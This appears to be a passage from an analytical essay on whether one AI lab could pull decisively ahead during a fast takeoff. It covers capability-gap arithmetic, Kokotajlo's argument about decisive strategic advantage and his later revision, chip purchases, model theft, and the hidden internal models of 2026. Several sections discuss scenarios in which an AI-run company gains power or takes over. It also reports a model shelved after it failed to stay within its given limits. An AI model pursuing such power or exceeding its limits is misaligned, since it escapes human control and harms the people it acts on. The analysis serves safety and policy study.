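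Copying seems to push customers towards cheaper models for easy work. The head of one software company told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were too expensive. Mozilla's head of technology said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If a leader can charge high prices only for what followers can't do yet, it has to keep improving to keep its income, so copying could increase investment instead of reducing it. But nobody can observe how much the labs would have spent if copying had been impossible.

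Labs can also respond by sharing less. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication removes the reason to race, but real labs can instead sell access to their best model to only a few trusted customers, or keep it to themselves. Rivals then can't train on its answers and have to work out for themselves what it can do. Scaling01 suspects that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding their strongest models, mainly because they weren't sure what the law would allow. If so, some of the followers' recent catching up was with models that were no longer the leaders' best.

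## Whether one lab could pull away from the rest

A follower can stay exactly four months behind the leader and still fall further behind in ability, because the leader may achieve more in four months than it used to. The capability gap between two labs depends on both the time lag and the pace of progress:

capability gap = pace × time lag

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts frontier progress on the Capabilities Index at 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year since. At those rates, a lab four months behind the leader would have been less than 3 points behind before the change and 5 points behind after it. At ten times the present pace, the same lag would be a gap of 50 points, more than the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three and a half years apart. Globaia puts the distance from GPT-4 to the current frontier at 52 points.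 Even by that count, a lab four months behind would be almost as far from the leader as GPT-4 is from today's best models.

Strictly, the gap is everything the leader has gained during the lag, so "pace" means the average over those months, which matters while progress is still speeding up. Chan and colleagues estimate that a fully automated software loop would take about 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. Over the last four of those months, the pace would average only about five times today's, so the gap would be roughly 25 points when the pace reached tenfold. If that pace held, the gap would reach 50 points four months later.

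It is hard to say how much a 50-point gap would matter. Ord points out that nobody has a natural unit for intelligence, and that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, for example, a 400-point rating lead gives a player odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives odds of a hundred to one. Points on Epoch AI's index may work similarly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a 5-point gap corresponds to roughly twice the efficiency and a 50-point gap to about two thousand times. Nobody has tested that conversion over so large a range, but it suggests that a gap ten times as large could mean far more than ten times the advantage.

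### Kokotajlo's argument

People who expect a gradual takeoff often conclude that no single project will dominate, because rivals will always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with no sudden jumps, and argued as follows:

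1. In the industrial era, a country whose technology was 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and the leading AI project could well have one.
4. The project could keep its lead for several years by hoarding its discoveries.

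He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way. He meant only that the project would be able to take over, and it might be too cautious to try.

He uses military examples to argue that a 30-year lead is valuable. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. No country has ever had such a lead over all its contemporaries, so this estimate is his judgement about a hypothetical war.

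To explain how a project could keep its lead, he imagines several projects that each make discoveries and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use a published discovery, but only the project that made a hoarded one can use it. A project with more ideas to draw on also finds new ones faster, so the project with the largest hoard keeps extending its lead, even though the rest of the world together discovers far more than it does. This answers the common objection that a project would have to out-invent everyone else combined before it could dominate.

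Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would leak less than a whole economy, and he expected research to speed up much more than spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the Americans to build a bomb.

Today's leads look rather short for this argument. If a decisive lead equals 30 years of industrial-era progress, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then, and a four-month lead only if it is at least 90 times as fast. When one company has taken the top score on Epoch AI's index from another, it has typically been only about seven weeks of progress ahead. For a lead that short to be decisive, progress would have to be more than 200 times as fast, which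 is well outside Kokotajlo's range.

### Why he changed his mind

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

He compares the labs to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If every lab relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Discoveries that everybody can use are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

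The same calculation works on Epoch AI's index. Suppose a follower is four months and 5 points behind when progress speeds up tenfold, from 15 to 150 points a year. Some of the speed-up comes from methods and tools that both labs get on the same day. The rest comes from the leader's private work, which the follower needs four months to match. The faster pace adds 45 extra points in four months, and the leader's lead grows only by the share of those points that comes from its private work.

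| Share of the speed-up that is private to the leader | Gap after four months | Time lag after four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 12 days |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 23 days |
| 30% | 18.5 points | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 27.5 points | 10 weeks |
| All | 50 points | 4 months |

Unless the whole speed-up is private, the time lag gets shorter while the gap stays the same or grows. The gap seems more relevant to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo's own second step implies this, since 30 years at the old pace and 3 years at ten times the pace are the same amount of progress. But a lead of 5 points isn't decisive today, and it won't become decisive just because the whole field moves faster. The leader would have to widen it, which only private progress can do.

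Kokotajlo still thinks one company could pull away from the rest. He guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. A commenter on his review added that leaks, spying and job changes depend on people and may not speed up along with research, which would make hoarding research easier than it used to be. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

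The private share of the present speed-up is hard to measure. Labs sell their coding agents, which speeds up research everywhere, but each lab uses its own best agents first. In Epoch AI's table of public scores, Anthropic's best released model was 5 points behind OpenAI's in December 2025 and nearly a point ahead in June 2026. A private speed-up at Anthropic could explain that gain, but if there was one, it did not keep Anthropic in front for long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 in September, more than four points above Claude Fable 5. By mid-November, the two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Neither lab has visibly pulled away from the other, although either may have a better model that it hasn't released.

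### When the follower starts the same loop later

If two labs are otherwise equal but the follower's AI begins to improve itself four months after the leader's, the follower stays four months behind. The capability gap grows as long as self-improvement keeps speeding up. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency at first doubles about every four and a half months, so the leader's software is 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's. By the time progress is ten times as fast, the leader's software is about 18 times as efficient.

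A weaker loop shrinks the leader's advantage instead. Suppose efficiency first doubles in six months and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The leader starts out 1.6 times as efficient as its rival but is only 1.1 times as efficient after ten doublings. Its head start in time stays the same, but the efficiency gap narrows as progress slows.

Ord expects the loop's acceleration to end when rounds of self-improvement can't get any shorter. If each round then takes a month and doubles efficiency, a leader four months ahead stays 16 times as efficient as its rival.

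*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an overview of the main positions, treats the speed of a takeoff and the number of leading projects as separate questions. Even in an intelligence explosion, progress might accelerate uniformly, so that no project gets a chance to pull ahead. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to be concentrated in very few systems, while Christiano, like Hanson, expects it to be spread among many. The overview also notes that high fixed costs could keep out competitors and leave only a few leading projects even if progress is continuous. The cost of frontier AI can therefore reduce the number of labs in the race without giving any of them a growing lead.

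### When the leader reaches a ceiling

The gap closes if the leader hits a limit and the follower reaches it four months later. Ord lists several possible limits. Training data may lack information about some subjects. Neural networks may peak well below what another design could reach on the same chips, and silicon chips have limits of their own. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.

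Some ceilings could differ between labs. Ord thinks self-improvement might stall because of weaknesses in the AI that started it, so a follower that began with a better design could end up more capable than the leader. An intelligence explosion could also stop at a level where a small lab's new idea still mattered a great deal.

The maximum score on a test is easy to mistake for a limit on ability. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its average time between failures can rise without limit, but its percentage of correct answers can't go above 100. Once two labs' systems both score 100%, the test can't distinguish them, even if one could solve much harder problems. GPT-6 Astra scores nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

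In the months before the follower reaches the ceiling, a leader with a very large lead could use it to take chips or political power. The follower wouldn't get those back just by catching up technically.

### When the leader buys more chips

Buying more chips could widen both the leader's gap and its time lag over a rival, because the leader would improve faster instead of just following the same path earlier. In the standard model of software progress, a lab with twice the research computing advances about 1.5 times as fast if λ, the benefit of extra research effort, is 0.6. If the follower gained 15 points in a year and the leader 22.5, a gap of 5 points would grow to 12.5. The follower, at its own pace, would then need ten months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

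A lab can pull away by acquiring more computing power, using profits from its AI, investors' money, or money that the AI earns by itself. Buying or renting chips from a rival works especially well because the rival loses what the lab gains. If two labs have 100 units of computing power each and one rents 30 from the other, it ends up with 130 units to its rival's 70, nearly twice as much. Anthropic made this kind of deal for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, although xAI kept its larger site, Colossus 2.

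Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If two labs started with equal spending and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would be spending 1.8 times as much as the other after two years. But Anthropic started from a very low base of $433 million in 2023, so its faster growth has mostly helped it catch up.

Construction time would slow the leader down in a takeoff that lasted only a year. The leader could outbid other labs for existing chips, but the largest owners of those chips, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, support several labs and compete with them. These companies would have good reasons not to let one customer dominate them. In a five-year takeoff, the leader would have more time to accumulate chips, but its rivals would also have more time to copy its ideas.

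### When the follower copies or steals

Stealing the leader's model closes most of the gap immediately. Suppose progress is ten times as fast as today, so the leader gains 12.5 points a month. If the leader is 50 points ahead and the follower steals a month-old model from the leader, the gap falls to 12.5 points.

Whether the gap stays closed depends on how many chips the thief has. If the thief has only a tenth of the leader's research computing and λ is 0.6, its research goes a quarter as fast as the leader's. The gap then grows by about 9 points a month and is back to 50 points in four months, unless the thief steals another model. A thief with as many chips as the leader could keep up.

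Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that China has a clear path to being competitive in superintelligence unless American labs drastically improve their security. But even if Chinese labs stole a model, they would have fewer chips to run it on than American labs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. This compares single sites, not whole countries, but it suggests that stealing one model wouldn't be enough to make China competitive.

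Legal copying closes the gap more slowly, and its effect depends on whether copying speeds up along with AI progress. If a follower always needs four months to reproduce the leader's methods, the capability gap widens as progress accelerates. But reproducing a method is itself research, so the follower's AI could help shorten that delay.

### What a lab could do with a large gap

Ord says that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival system a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. They think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten or attack it first. They add that the spread of technology could help preserve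 those checks.

A company would find it much harder than a state to turn a technical lead into power. Christiano has said a major country could plausibly pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he doubts that a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often take control of large ones. He imagines a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism strengthened by AI. In this scenario, he usually assumes AI has already taken over the company.

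A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably take over by military force, without any clever new form of persuasion. That would be an upper limit on the advantage required, and no lab is close to it. Anthropic's revenue of $46 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output. A lab would therefore need some ability that gave it far more power than its money could, such as a great superiority in cyber attacks.

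A lab might have a decisive lead in one such ability while its rivals were ahead in others. Kokotajlo thought that if taking over the world required many abilities, uneven progress in each might average out, so that power stayed fairly evenly spread. This seems right for a conventional war, which needs factories, soldiers and supplies. It is less reassuring for attacks on computer networks, where one ability could be enough to do a lot of damage.

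The gap and the time lag also matter for different purposes. A leader that is 50 points and four months ahead may be able to dominate its rival, but it can pause for only four months before the rival catches up. Situational Awareness argues that every month of lead matters for safety because labs in a tight race will abandon caution. On that view, a leader needs time more than it needs a large gap, and shared progress shortens the time it has.

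The best-known scenario with a single leader is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company created to avoid singling out a real one, as it builds the largest data centres the world has seen. OpenBrain's lead is an assumption of the story and isn't evidence that a real lab will get one. *AI 2027* has two endings that follow from roughly the same premises, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one, so even in the scenario, having a lead doesn't determine how a company uses it.

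The research organisation Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers it possible that software alone could drive a takeoff. If it did, a leader might pull ahead without building anything outsiders could see. Forethought thinks governments can make a single leader less likely. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Its *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* adds that governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

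These measures would increase the proportion of progress that is shared, and shared progress kept the gap small in Kokotajlo's revised argument. They would also keep more rivals competing, and might give more people access to dangerous abilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see a similar trade-off in a slow takeoff, which would give competitors time to develop alternatives. They aren't sure that having many powerful AI systems would be better overall, but they expect it to preserve more of the existing balance of power and to be less vulnerable to the failure of any single system.

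### How a lead can stay hidden

A lab decides when to release a model, and its own staff normally use it first. The best public model can therefore be much less capable than the best internal one, and the public may see a sudden jump at release even though the lab's progress was gradual.

Suppose a lab improves its internal model by 12.5 points every month, as in the earlier example, and releases a version every four months. Its researchers see four moderate steps, while the public sees a single jump of 50 points. In discussing self-improvement, Ord makes the related point that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

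Concentration makes it easier for one lab to pull away, because with fewer capable labs it is more likely that none releases its model. Suppose each lab that reaches some level of ability has a 50% chance of releasing its model within a month, independently of the others. With five such labs, the chance that none of them releases its model in that month is about 3%. With two it is 25%, and with one it is 50%. Real labs' decisions aren't independent. A rival's release can push a lab to respond, but labs can also hold back for the same reason, such as worry about cyberattacks or uncertainty about the law.

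But the cost of frontier AI makes it hard for a lab to leave the market for years without a government or very patient investors behind it. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project could "go quiet" and live off investors for about five years, citing DeepMind, which was losing roughly $1 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year and the company sold nothing, the $112.4 billion it held at the end of June would cover computing and infrastructure for about fifteen months, not counting salaries and other expenses.

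High costs give a lab a reason to sell some of its models, but not necessarily its newest one. A lab could keep its lead by selling older models to pay for chips while only its staff and a few partners use the best one.

### The hidden models of 2026

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, which has an estimated score of 161, for weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, partners in Project Glasswing also used the model to find and fix security flaws before its public release.

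The best Claude model available to customers without special access scored 155 in February, 156 in April and 158 at the end of May. Claude Fable 5 then scored 162.5 on 9 June. That last increase equalled almost four months of ordinary progress at the frontier, and it came in under two weeks. But Anthropic had had a model nearly as good as Fable 5 since at least early April, so most of the jump came from giving customers access to capability it already had.

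Mythos Preview also left traces outsiders could see. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch AI thinks AI was probably finding flaws on a large scale. This kind of evidence may be one of the better ways to notice a hidden model, but it arrives late, and a lab that used its model only for research might leave none.

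A more striking case is the unreleased OpenAI model that wrote 722 mathematics manuscripts, which the company published on 6 October (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). OpenAI had used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so the model had existed for at least some weeks. OpenAI checked many of the proofs with formal software but warned that the others might contain errors.

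To outsiders, this looked like years of mathematical progress in one day. Some of that abruptness came from the timing of publication, because a model can produce papers over weeks or months and a company can release them all together. Outsiders can't tell from the number of results whether OpenAI's model improved suddenly or through a series of versions that nobody else saw. Christiano's comparison with machine learning would be more informative if OpenAI disclosed when its models could first produce such results.

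Public releases can leave out a whole step in a lab's progress. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the next public version was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI says the newer model scores 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.1 Astra may already have had some of that improvement, so the steps between successive models were probably smaller than the step between public releases.

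InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "high" level for AI self-improvement. A model that speeds up AI research is useful to its makers before they sell it, so OpenAI's researchers could have been using this one for some time before its public release.

### The delay between internal use and release

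Labs don't regularly publish this delay, so the evidence comes from a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it seven months later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after the model's first known internal use, and nine weeks after that it released Fable 5, its first widely available model with a score as high. OpenAI kept its mathematics model private for at least several weeks, and it never went ahead with the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

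These cases are too few and too different to give a typical delay. They are also the ones that attracted attention, and labs may release more ordinary models much sooner. The dates don't always measure the same thing, because a lab may start using an early version of a model months before it finishes the version it sells.

The gap formula applies to this delay too. At 15 points a year, a six-week delay puts the public about 1.7 points behind the lab's staff, and a fifteen-week delay about 4.3 points. At ten times that pace, the gaps would grow to about 17 and 43 points even if the lab released models as promptly as it does now. Releases take time because the lab has to test a model, fix any problems and prepare it for customers, and more dangerous models may need longer tests.

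Chan and colleagues note that companies could automate much of their AI research without outsiders seeing it. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies have to disclose. They suggest that labs report the share of research done by AI, the pace of progress, and how they decide to use new systems more widely inside the company. They also suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a lab uses a model internally. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.
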